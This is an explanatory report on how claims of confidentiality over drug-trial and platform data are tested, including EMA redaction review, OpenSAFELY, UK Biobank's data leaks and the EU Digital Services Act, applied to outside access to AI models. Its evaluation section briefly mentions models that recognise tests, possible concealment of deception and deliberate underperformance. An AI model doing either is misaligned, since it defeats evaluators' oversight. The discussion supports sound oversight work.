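Tamiflu and paroxetine are famous because they went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how companies ordinarily use confidentiality. Marquardsen, Ogden and Gøtzsche (2018) took a less selective sample in *Redactions in protocols for drug trials*, using Denmark's freedom of information law to request protocols that an ethics committee had approved between October 2012 and March 2013. For company-sponsored trials, they received 17 protocols with redactions and nine without. In five more cases the companies refused to allow any release, and in three others documents were missing.

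Getting even this much took three years, and one company, Sanofi-Aventis, sued the national ethics committee to prevent disclosure and lost, according to MDedge's *Trial protocols redacted by industry sponsors*. Protocols for trials without a commercial sponsor were redacted far less often, and 34 of 36 arrived with nothing removed.

The researchers checked 22 important items in each protocol. Companies had most often hidden how they would analyse the data, deal with missing results, define the outcomes and detect side effects. They had also hidden whether the sponsor could look at results while the trial was running, who owned the data and whether the investigators were free to publish. Earlier research had found that published trials are least trustworthy in these areas. Marquardsen and colleagues could not identify a legitimate reason for the redactions.

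That verdict is partly a matter of opinion. The companies redacted the protocols before the researchers received them, so the researchers had to judge mainly from which topics were missing. One of the researchers, Peter Gøtzsche, was a prominent critic of the drug industry. The inconsistency of the redactions is harder to dispute. They differed widely between companies, and even between protocols from the same company. If describing how a trial records side effects helped competitors, a company would probably hide it every time.

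The industry's defenders could not explain the redactions much better. Gillies O'Bryan-Tear, who worked part-time in the industry, called the study subjective and objected to any suggestion of misconduct. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to drug trial protocol redactions by industry sponsors*, he pointed out that regulators see every protocol in full. He could understand why a company might hide its assumptions about how well a drug would work, or its agreements with investigators, but found it hard to see why anyone would redact how side effects were collected, since regulators prescribe the method. He guessed that companies were unsure what to reveal and "erred on the side of caution".

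He is probably right about many of the redactions. Lawyers seldom get into trouble for redacting too much, but they might for disclosing a secret. AI developers' lawyers presumably face the same incentives, so a reviewer who finds an unjustified redaction should not assume it hides something bad.

Some of the hidden subjects were awkward for the companies, though. In *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021), the same research group examined 42 trials with industry involvement from the same set of requests. It found limits on the investigators' right to publish in 30 of them. In 23, the company could stop the trial early without giving a specific reason. The forms that patients read before agreeing to take part did not mention the publication limits in any of the 30 trials. Patients had an interest in knowing such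 terms, though a company may well regard them as private business. To read the documents, the researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements that prevented them from publishing detailed examples, so readers have to take their findings on trust.

Redaction seems to have spread since then. Balaban, Mohyuddin and colleagues (2023), in *Projecting complete redaction of clinical trial protocols (RAPTURE)*, examined 268 protocols from large trials in leading medical journals. None of those from 2010 had redactions, but 60.8% of those from 2021 did, mostly in the sections on statistics. The paper jokingly extrapolates this trend to predict that companies will redact entire protocols some time between 2073 and 2136, but the trend up to 2021 is real.

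### An agency that checks every proposed redaction

The EMA now publishes clinical study reports without waiting for anyone to ask. It adopted this policy, known as Policy 0070, in 2014 and put the first reports online in October 2016. Its starting point, quoted in BioPharm International's *EMA Responds to Questions about Confidential Information*, is that "the overwhelming majority of data in clinical reports is not commercially confidential". A company that wants to keep something back has to go through these steps:

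1. It sends the agency the documents with its proposed redactions marked, and a table that justifies each one.
2. The agency accepts or rejects each proposal. To pass, the information must not already be public, and its release must threaten a legitimate economic interest.
3. The company sends a final version with only the accepted redactions.
4. The agency publishes that version on a website, whose users agree not to try to identify patients.

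EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) reports that in the first year the agency published about 1.3 million pages of documents from 54 applications. Companies had proposed 454 commercial redactions, and the agency rejected 345 of them (76%). Only 134 pages, about 0.01% of the total, had anything removed for commercial reasons.

In 216 of the rejected proposals, the company had not justified the redaction well enough, and in 172, half of all the rejections, the information was already public. A proposal could be rejected for more than one reason. A company that asks for secrecy about something already public has evidently not checked, and a reviewer can often find the information with a web search. An AI developer's claim that a fact is secret would be easy to test in the same way.

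Companies did have some real secrets. The agency accepted 109 proposals, of which 39 concerned the exact composition of a product. Others covered laboratory methods, plans for future development and contracts with suppliers. Of the 28 applications in which a company asked for commercial redactions, 19 ended up with at least one. But overall, companies tried to protect about four times as much as they could justify.

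For the 76% figure, the agency counted a proposal once for every document in which it appeared, so a company that repeated one bad claim across ten documents added ten rejections. The policy also covers only clinical documents, which contain few of a company's most valuable manufacturing secrets. A similar check on an AI developer's training methods might well uphold a larger share of the claims.

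Companies redacted far more to protect patients' privacy than to protect commercial secrets. A case narrative describes one patient, often one who suffered a serious side effect. Companies removed the narratives completely from 27 of the 38 applications that contained them, and in 11 applications they redacted side effects throughout the reports. The agency advised companies on how to make patients anonymous but largely let them choose the method. It acknowledged that removing whole narratives makes the reports less useful. A mislabelled suicide attempt like those in Study 329 might appear only in a case narrative, so the commercial redactions, which the agency controlled most strictly, mattered least to an outside reviewer.

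The companies' privacy precautions may also have worked. In that first year, the agency received no reports that anyone had identified a patient. However, it once published a document with redactions that readers could see through, and took it down after a member of the public pointed this out.

### The 2020 rulings

Two companies went to court to challenge the EMA's decisions to release reports on request. PTC Therapeutics objected to the release of a study report on a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. MSD Animal Health objected to the release of safety studies on a flea and tick treatment. Both argued that the law should presume such reports to be confidential as a whole, because a competitor could use them as a road map.

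The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for the agency in both cases in January 2020. It held that the agency may apply a general presumption of confidentiality but does not have to, and can instead examine each document. A company that objects must explain specifically how releasing a given passage would harm its commercial interests, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical.

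The companies' argument was serious. The court's legal adviser, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, had recommended the opposite result, with a presumption in favour of secrecy. A collection of facts can be worth more to a rival than any one of them, and examining a document passage by passage may miss this. But a company can also describe that sort of harm by saying what a rival could do only with the combined facts.

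### Did the predicted commercial harm happen?

The companies were right that competitors would read their reports once they were published. The EMA surveyed users of its website in 2017, and 62% of the 131 who replied worked for or with the drug industry. Some said they wanted to keep up with what their competitors were doing. Doshi and Jefferson note that the documents the agency releases on request also go mainly to industry.

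It is much less clear that rivals gained anything of value. The agency's statistics count redactions, readers and downloads, not lost sales. Companies' requests for redactions are only weak evidence that publication did no commercial harm, and do not establish it. Companies asked for commercial redactions in 52% of applications in the policy's first year, but in only 7 of 46 for Covid-19 products published in 2022, according to *Transparency*, a presentation by an EMA official (Quigley, 2023). The agency accepted redactions in three. Companies that had suffered from earlier publications would presumably have asked for more protection. However, they may have learned which requests would fail, and Covid-19 products attracted unusual public attention.

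The Tamiflu case suggests a different kind of harm. Roche stood to lose a lot of money if governments learned what the trials had found and decided that the drug was not worth stockpiling. A trade secret protects a company against losses from a rival copying its work, rather than from customers learning about its product. When an AI developer says that disclosure would be commercially damaging, a reviewer should ask which kind of loss it means.

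Companies can also keep confidential information from being published by leaving it out of their reports. A senior official at the drug company Janssen advised others that this was the safest approach, according to Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy*. Moving a manufacturing detail to another document that the regulator also reads does no harm, but dropping it from the record altogether would. A low redaction rate is therefore reassuring only if someone also checks that the reports are as detailed as they used to be.

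### Suspension and restart

The policy kept its legal support, but the agency soon lacked the staff to carry it out. In the first year it could not meet its target of publishing within 60 days of a decision on a drug. Then Britain's departure from the EU forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam, and in 2018 it suspended the programme to save resources for the move. From 2020 it made an exception for Covid-19 products.

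People could still ask for individual documents, but this was a poor substitute. Nine of Doshi and Jefferson's earlier requests had taken a median of 43 weeks, and the slowest took 186. The documents for one recent request had arrived in 22 batches averaging 289 pages each, and the researchers had 15 working days to appeal against the redactions in a batch.

The agency restarted the policy in September 2023, at first only for medicines with a new active substance. The original version had also covered generic drugs and new uses for existing ones. Companies must still justify every redaction they propose, according to Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data for medicinal products*. The agency now warns them not to black out whole pages or paragraphs, and says it does not expect clinical documents to contain any commercially confidential information.

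## Can patient records be studied without being handed over?

The EMA publishes clinical study reports, which mostly describe groups of patients. A researcher who wants to look for mislabelled side effects, or to recalculate a result for older women only, needs a separate record for each patient. Hardly anyone thinks those records should be published online, even without names. Medicine has two main ways to let researchers use them. Either an independent panel decides who may see the records from a trial, or the records stay where they are and the researcher sends a program to run on them.

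### Letting a panel decide

Several services take requests for drug companies' trial data. The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project handles Johnson & Johnson's trials, among others. GSK set up ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com in 2013, and other companies later joined. Vivli opened in 2018 and is the world's largest repository of clinical trials, according to *Health Data Sharing Platforms*. Researchers can download some of its data, but the rest stays in a secure online workspace.

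An applicant first checks whether the service lists the trial, and can send an inquiry if it doesn't. The application must explain the research question and the planned analysis. *Tau-targeting antisense oligonucleotide MAPTRx in mild Alzheimer’s disease*, which reports a trial by the drug company Biogen, describes the next steps. Vivli and Biogen check that the application is complete and fits the company's policies, and then an independent panel reviews it. An approved applicant signs an agreement that protects patients from re-identification, and works on records without names in a secure workspace. Daiichi Sankyo, another company that uses Vivli, allows a year for this work, according to *Efficacy and safety of esaxerenone (CS-3150) in Japanese patients*.

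The panel is useful because it has no drug to sell. Even Roche, which had spent years withholding its Tamiflu reports, was using such a panel by 2020. *Fenebrutinib in H1 antihistamine-refractory chronic spontaneous urticaria* explains that Roche let a panel run by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, decide who should get its patient-level data.

But companies still control much of what reaches a panel. Daiichi Sankyo reserves the right to refuse an applicant who poses a "competitive risk". The sponsor of *Cemiplimab plus chemotherapy versus chemotherapy alone in non-small cell lung cancer* considers sharing patients' data only after major health authorities have approved the drug for the use in question, so data on a drug that fails may never become available. YODA does not support requests for data to use in lawsuits, according to *Amivantamab plus lazertinib in osimertinib-relapsed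 EGFR-mutant advanced non-small cell lung cancer*. This keeps out lawyers who are searching for anything they can use, but litigation revealed who had written the article on Study 329.

*Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* reports why some Johnson & Johnson trials were unavailable to researchers. By August 2018, researchers had sent 161 inquiries about trials that they could not find on YODA's list or were unsure about. The answered inquiries covered 207 trials, and the company could make 124 of them (60%) available. None of the other 83 was unavailable because the company could not adequately remove identifying details. The main reasons were that the trial was still running or had finished less than 18 months earlier (26 trials), was outside the project's scope (25), concerned a product without regulatory approval (17), or could not be shared because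 of a partner company (13).

Those figures are eight years old and cover one company, and today's language models might re-identify some of the patients. Still, drug companies had long cited patient privacy as a reason for secrecy, yet it accounted for none of the obstacles recorded trial by trial. An AI developer could keep the same kind of table for the requests it refuses.

Eligible requests seem to be approved fairly easily. The US National Cancer Institute runs its own archive for two large cancer-screening trials. From November 2012 to October 2016, it approved 199 of 215 requests for one trial (93%) and 214 of 240 for the other (89%), according to *Data sharing in clinical trials*. It rejected requests mainly because the data could not answer the applicant's question. The institute is a public body with no competitors, so a company might be stricter. Approval rates also exclude trials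 whose data a company never offers.

### Promises to share on request

Many researchers skip the panel and write in their papers that they will share data on reasonable request. Gabelica and colleagues tested this promise in 2022 by asking for the data behind 1,792 such papers. They received usable data for only 123 (6.9%), according to *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*. The other researchers declined or never answered.

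A smaller test in surgery went no better. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* covers 130 trials, half published before medical journal editors adopted a policy on data-sharing statements and half after. Five papers promised data on request, but none of the five teams replied when the researchers followed the instructions in their papers. The researchers obtained data for four trials in all, two from before the policy and two from after, all from teams whose papers had made no statement about sharing.

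Some of the silent authors had probably changed jobs or lost the files. Either way, the promise did not help the person asking, because nobody had a duty to answer and nobody faced consequences for not answering. YODA's staff, by contrast, had answered 159 of their 161 inquiries. When a developer says it will consider requests from qualified researchers, it would help to know who reads the requests, how long they have to answer and whether anyone publishes the results.

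### Sending the program to the records

Family doctors in England hold a record for nearly everyone in the country. Earlier plans to copy these records into a central database and distribute them from there alarmed the public, and 3 million people opted out, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024). The institute, at the University of Oxford, built OpenSAFELY during the Covid-19 pandemic so that researchers could analyse the records without receiving them. OpenSAFELY describes the procedure in detail:

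1. The researcher writes a program on an ordinary computer and tests it on dummy data, which has the same structure as the real records but describes nobody.
2. Once NHS England, which controls the service, has approved the project, the researcher submits the program.
3. The program runs automatically in the data centre of a company that already stores the records for doctors.
4. The researcher sees only the resulting tables and graphs, and error messages if something went wrong, in a closed viewing area.
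5. Before any result leaves that area, at least two trained people check that it reveals nothing about an individual. Each can approve it, ask for a change or reject it.
6. A public website logs every run. The researcher must publish the program along with the results, or within 12 months of first running it on real records if the project comes to nothing.

Programmers normally find their mistakes by looking at the data as they work. With realistic dummy data, they can find most of them without seeing a patient's file. The dummy data also makes the program safe to publish, since its author never had a real record that could end up in it.

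OpenSAFELY's designers think removing names does very little for privacy in records this detailed, so the system does not depend on it. Even without names, someone could find a celebrity's file using facts already reported in newspapers. Remote execution provides what Trask and colleagues call input privacy, and the checkers provide output privacy. Outsiders can see which analysis the researcher ran from the public log and published code, but they still have to trust the operators to have logged it correctly.

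By late 2024 the service covered 58 million patient records and had supported 181 projects and 86 peer-reviewed papers. The Bennett Institute's *Essential infrastructure* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the UK's official Covid-19 inquiry named it among the systems that had helped in the pandemic. The British Medical Association and the privacy group medConfidential had objected to earlier national schemes, but both wrote to the government in support of this one. Most checks take less than a week.

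The arrangement depends on the companies that store the records, which can block access for reasons unrelated to privacy. As of January 2026, researchers could not use the records held by Optum, one of the two main suppliers, until Optum and NHS England agreed on funding.

Researchers who run a program on patient records remotely, without seeing them, can't notice anything unexpected in them. A program that counted side effects in Study 329 under their original labels would have missed the mislabelled suicidal behaviour. Remote execution works well for questions the researcher knows how to ask, such as how often something happened, but poorly for detecting wrong categories.

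### UK Biobank's missing check

UK Biobank, a charity, holds health data and biological samples from 500,000 volunteers. When it opened to researchers in 2012, it let them download the data with names and addresses removed. They signed an agreement to keep the data safe and delete it when their project ended. About 1,500 institutions had permission to take copies. By 2026, some 700 had failed to confirm that they had deleted theirs, according to a report by the charity's own oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026).

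Copies of patients' data leaked mostly through carelessness. Scientific journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers uploaded patients' data along with it to the code-sharing site GitHub. In the forum post *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, the privacy researcher Cynddl counted 110 takedown notices from UK Biobank against 197 code repositories. OpenSAFELY also requires its users to publish their code, but they have no patients' data to upload by accident.

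In March 2026 *The Guardian* reported dozens of such exposures. One file contained hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. With a volunteer's permission, a reporter found the volunteer's diagnoses using their month and year of birth and the details of one major operation. Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants that there was no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified". That may be true, but the reporter needed only facts that a relative or colleague might know, and someone who identified a participant this way would be unlikely to tell UK Biobank.

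By then UK Biobank had moved most research to an online platform. From August 2024 the platform marked the original data files as impossible to download. Researchers could still export their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained patients' records. UK Biobank knew about this gap. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England not to put family doctors' records on the platform until it could check what researchers exported, but it left the rest of the data there without that check.

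On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. UK Biobank found over 160 listings that mentioned it. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer individual participants' data. A minister, Ian Murray, told parliament that three Chinese institutions had downloaded the data legitimately, according to The News' *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China* (2026). The oversight committee gave a different account, in which the hospitals involved in two of the cases said that someone not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. UK Biobank believes that the people responsible altered the records and exported them from the platform. It could not independently verify what the hospitals said, and the third case is still partly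 unexplained.

UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, and Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings. But UK Biobank's monitoring had missed all of the listings, and the independent expert who advised the committee thought UK Biobank might never have known about them without the tip-off. medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) complains that UK Biobank had told its funders and members that it ran a secure data environment. The complaint is fair, because the platform controlled who could log in much better than it controlled what they could take away.

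UK Biobank shut the platform to everyone, including researchers who had done nothing wrong and now risked missing thesis deadlines. UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*, a notice to its users, set out a gradual reopening from September, at first without downloads of results. People would then check a limited number of files by hand, and software would take over by early 2027. UK Biobank had put off manual checks partly because it estimated that they would need more than 80 full-time staff. The data was reopening in stages by December, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*. Few volunteers left over the affair. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed their withdrawal.

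Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, takes the case as evidence that someone must watch what applicants do after they get access, as well as review them beforehand. A check on outgoing files probably would have stopped these exports. A review panel would not have, because the projects had approval and the people who apparently exported the data were not the ones UK Biobank had vetted.

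The committee also raised a newer worry about outgoing files. It saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt an AI model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. A checker can read a table in a minute, but can't tell by looking at a file of model weights whether it contains somebody's medical history.

### A public body decides about trade secrets

Under the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation, companies and hospitals will have to make health data available for research and certain other purposes. These rules take effect on 26 March 2029, according to SPMS's *Health data holders and the European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation* (2025), a leaflet from a Portuguese health agency. Trade secrets do not exempt a company from them. Article 52 instead prescribes what happens when a holder says that its data contains one:

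1. The holder notifies a public authority, called a health data access body, and identifies the protected material.
2. The authority decides which legal, organisational and technical safeguards the material needs, such as a confidentiality agreement with the researcher.
3. If a serious risk to the secret would remain that no safeguard can satisfactorily address, the authority must refuse access.

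Under the health regulation, the authority makes the final decision and the holder can only object. JD Supra's *Preparing for the European Health Data Space* contrasts this with the EU's Data Act, which lets the holder make that decision first. The health regulation also gives the holder no right to compensation or a licence fee, as the law firm Skadden (2025) points out.

This is the best of the three designs considered here for testing a non-disclosure claim, because someone other than the holder has to decide whether a narrower form of access would be safe. The authority must also consider safeguards before it can refuse access, so a company can't block all access just by claiming a trade secret.

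Industry mainly objects that each country will apply the article differently. *Safeguarding IP and trade secrets in the EHDS* (2025), from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, asks for guidelines and for teams with legal, technical and industrial expertise inside the national authorities. This request is reasonable, because an official who does not understand a secret may give it away or, more likely, refuse everything to be safe. The European Commission will publish model contract terms, but they will not be binding, according to TEHDAS's *Workshop on IP rights and trade secrets in relation to the EHDS* (2026). Nobody will know how well the rule works for several years. It also covers only health data, and would probably not reach the logs of a general chatbot, even if many users ask it about their symptoms.

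### What AI developers could copy

Of all this, the dummy data would be the easiest to borrow. A developer could publish a few thousand invented conversations in the format of its real logs. A reviewer could then write and test a search without reading anyone's messages, and the developer could run it on the real logs and return the counts. Two people could check the counts first, and a public page could record that the search took place. A developer that refused this would have to name a harm that remains, and user privacy would not be a very good answer. (Protected chips could let outsiders confirm that the agreed search is the one that ran.)

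Checking the results should also take less work than in medicine. UK Biobank had to plan for tens of thousands of researchers. An AI developer would probably have only dozens of outside reviewers, so a small team could check their results by hand.

Other parts of the medical system would be harder to reproduce for AI. When Roche refused to release its Tamiflu reports, Doshi and Jefferson could ask the EMA for them, because drug companies must submit their trial reports to a regulator before they can sell a drug. Nobody outside an AI company routinely receives its logs or training data, and even the EU's AI Office normally gets summaries at most. If a developer refuses an outsider's request, the outsider usually has no one else to ask.

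Doctors also record diagnoses with standard codes, and OpenSAFELY's users share lists of these codes, so one team can reuse another's definition of diabetes. An AI developer's logs are mostly free text, in whatever format the company chose. To count the requests for help with a cyberattack, a reviewer would need another language model to read the conversations, and would then need to check how often that model was wrong. Some of this difference is a matter of time. British statisticians were working out rules for safe access to sensitive data in 2003, yet UK Biobank, which had adopted those rules, still left a gap that anyone with a borrowed login could use.

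The companies that run OpenSAFELY's programs store records for doctors, so they have little reason to care whether a study finds that a drug is dangerous. An AI developer that runs a reviewer's search on its own logs may have a large stake in the result. It could leave out a month of logs, and the reviewer would see only a lower count. Remote execution protects the privacy of the records equally well in both settings, but in AI somebody also has to check that the records are complete.

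Neither patient records nor model weights can be reliably recalled once copies get out, as UK Biobank's 700 unconfirmed deletions suggest. But a copied record reveals only what was already in it, while a thief can use copied weights for new tasks. Medicine's older practice of sending out copies under contract is therefore a bad precedent for weights. OpenSAFELY is a better one, because under a similar arrangement a reviewer could send a test to the developer's computers and receive only the scores.

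## What have tiered access programmes for researchers delivered?

A reviewer who gets only test scores from a developer's computers can answer only some questions about a model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, reviewed earlier studies and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access they needed. Lack of access often held the research back, but the kind of access required varied greatly between fields. They recommended a research interface that would give outsiders enough access for their work and no more. Tiered access programmes apply the same idea by matching defined levels of access to who the researcher is and what the question needs. Social media companies have tried this since 2018, with poor results, and AI developers have mostly offered researchers the lowest tier.

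### What an evaluator misses from outside

Until early 2024, companies that let outsiders test an unreleased or proprietary model usually gave them only black-box (question-and-answer) access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives several reasons why testing this way misses problems. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so evaluators can miss misbehaviour that only a certain phrase triggers. They also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a refusal may show only that a filter works. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

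An evaluator with deeper access has to guess less. An attack program can use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the output, to search for a message that defeats the safeguards. Fine-tuning, which is further training, can bring out an ability that normally stays hidden. But the evaluator still needs the data, the code or the developer's internal documents to find out which training data or design decision caused a fault.

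Casper and colleagues list ten techniques for testing the model itself. An evaluator can use all ten without a copy of the weights if they can run any process on the model while it stays on the developer's computers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, but only as the minimum for an audit. It argues that questioning a system is easy, works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last point is weaker now, because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, said this might explain the low rate of deception it measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

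### Three levels of access to a model

In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, proposed three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The levels combine access to the model, information about it and time to study it. They wanted to clarify the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it.

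| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can detect | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers before release, reasoning traces, versions without safety training, filters that can be switched off, an outline of training topics and safeguards, at least 20 working days | Obvious dangerous abilities and obvious ways around the safeguards | Misuse of the unprotected versions |
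| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, the probability of each piece of output, the filters' responses, details of internal test methods | Abilities that safety training has hidden, and weaknesses in particular safeguards | Leaked methods of bypassing safeguards, and clues to the model's size and design |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus a full view of the model's internal calculations, a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, more than 20 working days | Behaviour that questioning misses entirely, including deliberate underperformance on tests | Reconstruction of parts of the model, and leaked training methods |

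The output probabilities in AL2 can save an evaluator a lot of work. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 tries. By the rule of three, an evaluator would have to ask about 300,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The probabilities let the evaluator calculate the chance of that exact answer directly, although a model can phrase the same dangerous advice in many ways. The developer's worry about disclosing them is also reasonable, because researchers have used such probabilities to work out details of commercial models' internal structure.

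The usual labels for access are imprecise. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique, whereas Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access. A company that announces "grey-box access" should therefore list what it provided.

According to Charnock and colleagues, companies often failed to provide even AL1. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. No company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 working days, and no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The evidence that such methods find more comes from models with public weights.

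Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach", and they are probably right, since developers had already provided most of its parts at one time or another. OpenAI had allowed fine-tuning on outsiders' data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had shown British and American government testers details of their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so they may not have known about all the access some evaluators had.

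### Facebook and Social Science One

In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. A month later Facebook agreed to a safer way of sharing data with researchers. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One to run it. Charitable foundations would pay, academics would choose the projects, and Facebook would have no right to approve the findings before publication. Facebook would supply data on the web links its users saw and shared, so that researchers could study Facebook's effect on elections.

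King and Persily expected to have the data in about two months, but it took twenty. Facebook worried that detailed records could identify people and that releasing them might break EU privacy law. By April 2019 Social Science One had selected more than 60 researchers, who then waited for most of the data they were promised. That summer the foundations threatened to withdraw, and in December the project's leaders complained publicly about the delays.

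In February 2020 Facebook finally released figures on 38 million links. It had added random noise to the counts using differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's actions can affect the published numbers. The noise made small counts nearly useless but distorted large totals much less. Suppose the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 40, and 30 people in a group clicked on a link. The published figure could easily be negative. If a researcher adds up the counts for 10,000 such links, the true total is 300,000 clicks, but the standard deviation of the noise grows only with the square root of the number of links, to 40 × √10,000 = 4,000, or about 1.3% of the total.

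The data also contained a much larger error, unrelated to privacy. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the figures did not match Facebook's published report on its most widely viewed content. Facebook then admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not infer from their activity. Researchers had spent more than a year studying the data, and some had to redo their work.

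Facebook had told researchers about the noise, so they could allow for it. They had no way to correct for the missing users, even by adding up more links. Giglietto found the problem only because Facebook had published a second set of figures to compare with the first. A developer may have good privacy reasons for giving researchers noisy or summarised data, but the researchers still need some way to check the underlying data.

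Companies could also withdraw voluntary access at any time. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter, now X, ended free academic access to its data feed in 2023. The next year Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to track what spread on its platforms.

### What happens when a company objects under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act makes such access a legal duty for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(4), approved researchers can get internal data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, public health, minors and users' mental well-being. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), and researchers have been able to apply since late October 2025. If a company objects, the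 procedure works as follows:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator and explains why the project needs the data and how the team will protect it. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base has 80 working days to decide, or longer if it gives reasons.
2. If it approves, that regulator sends the company a formal request. It also sets the form of access, such as a transfer of the data or a secure workspace from which researchers cannot take it away.
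3. The company has 15 days to ask for a change, a limit set out in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. It can do so on only two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.
4. The company must propose at least one alternative. As the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* makes clear, this can be another route to the same data or different data that would serve the purpose.
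5. The regulator decides within 15 days. It considers whether the company has substantiated the danger, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the chosen form of access already prevents it.
6. If the company still disagrees, it has five working days to request mediation, at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part. Mediation must start within 20 working days of the request and end within 40 more, and if it fails, the regulator's decision stands. The company can go to court at any time.

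This is close to an ideal procedure for testing a non-disclosure claim. A company that says it does not have the data must show why, for example because the data is encrypted, and whether the problem is permanent. If it cites a trade secret, it must say what would go wrong under the form of access the regulator has chosen. Under the regulation's preamble, commercial considerations may justify stricter conditions but should not lead to automatic refusal. The duty to propose an alternative is especially useful because the company knows its data best. Under the European Health Data Space, by contrast, a public authority has to work out the safeguards.

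The procedure's main weakness is that it is slow. If everyone uses the full time allowed, an application can take nearly eight months to get through mediation, before any lawsuit.

### No approvals by September 2026

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, applied with a colleague for TikTok data on the day the EU's application portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to collect through TikTok's research tool, and for internal data such as reported posts and the company's guidelines for moderators. In February 2026 the Irish regulator that oversees TikTok, Coimisiún na Meán, rejected the request on five of seven points.

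Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, blame themselves for part of this. They failed to prove that they were university researchers because their documents were not in a language that the Irish regulator officially uses. The regulator also found that they had not shown enough independence from commercial interests, justified the data and time periods they asked for, met the security requirements or explained what they would publish. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. Two of the three researchers had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so other academics are likely to find it even harder.

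AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, applied in the first week, asking how many people still visit websites after a Google search instead of just reading the AI summary at the top of the page. In May 2026 a Commission official said that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and that none had obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). The day before, the Commission and national regulators had met the platforms to prepare for the first approvals (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*).

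There were still none in mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS that Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Weller also said that the catalogues in which companies must describe their data were superficial, which makes it hard to request the right data. Platforms had argued that researchers would handle sensitive data carelessly, although the same companies regularly sell data.

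A company can object to a request only after the regulator has approved it. Regulators stopped or delayed requests before that point and approved nobody for eleven months, so by September no company had needed to defend a trade secret under these rules. The delays so far are therefore little help in judging whether companies' objections are justified. Careful vetting is reasonable for data this sensitive, but the procedure has not yet given the public any evidence.

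The EU has more firmly enforced a simpler duty, in Article 40(12), which requires large platforms to let researchers collect data that is already public on their services. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, its first fine under the Act. One breach was obstructing this kind of research, partly through terms of service that forbade researchers to collect public posts automatically. The other two concerned X's blue check marks and its archive of advertisements. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). X could hardly cite trade secrecy for posts that anyone can read, so the case does not show how the Commission would treat a refusal to share internal data.

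### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act has no category for AI models, but on 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It is the first chatbot to be designated under the Act, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

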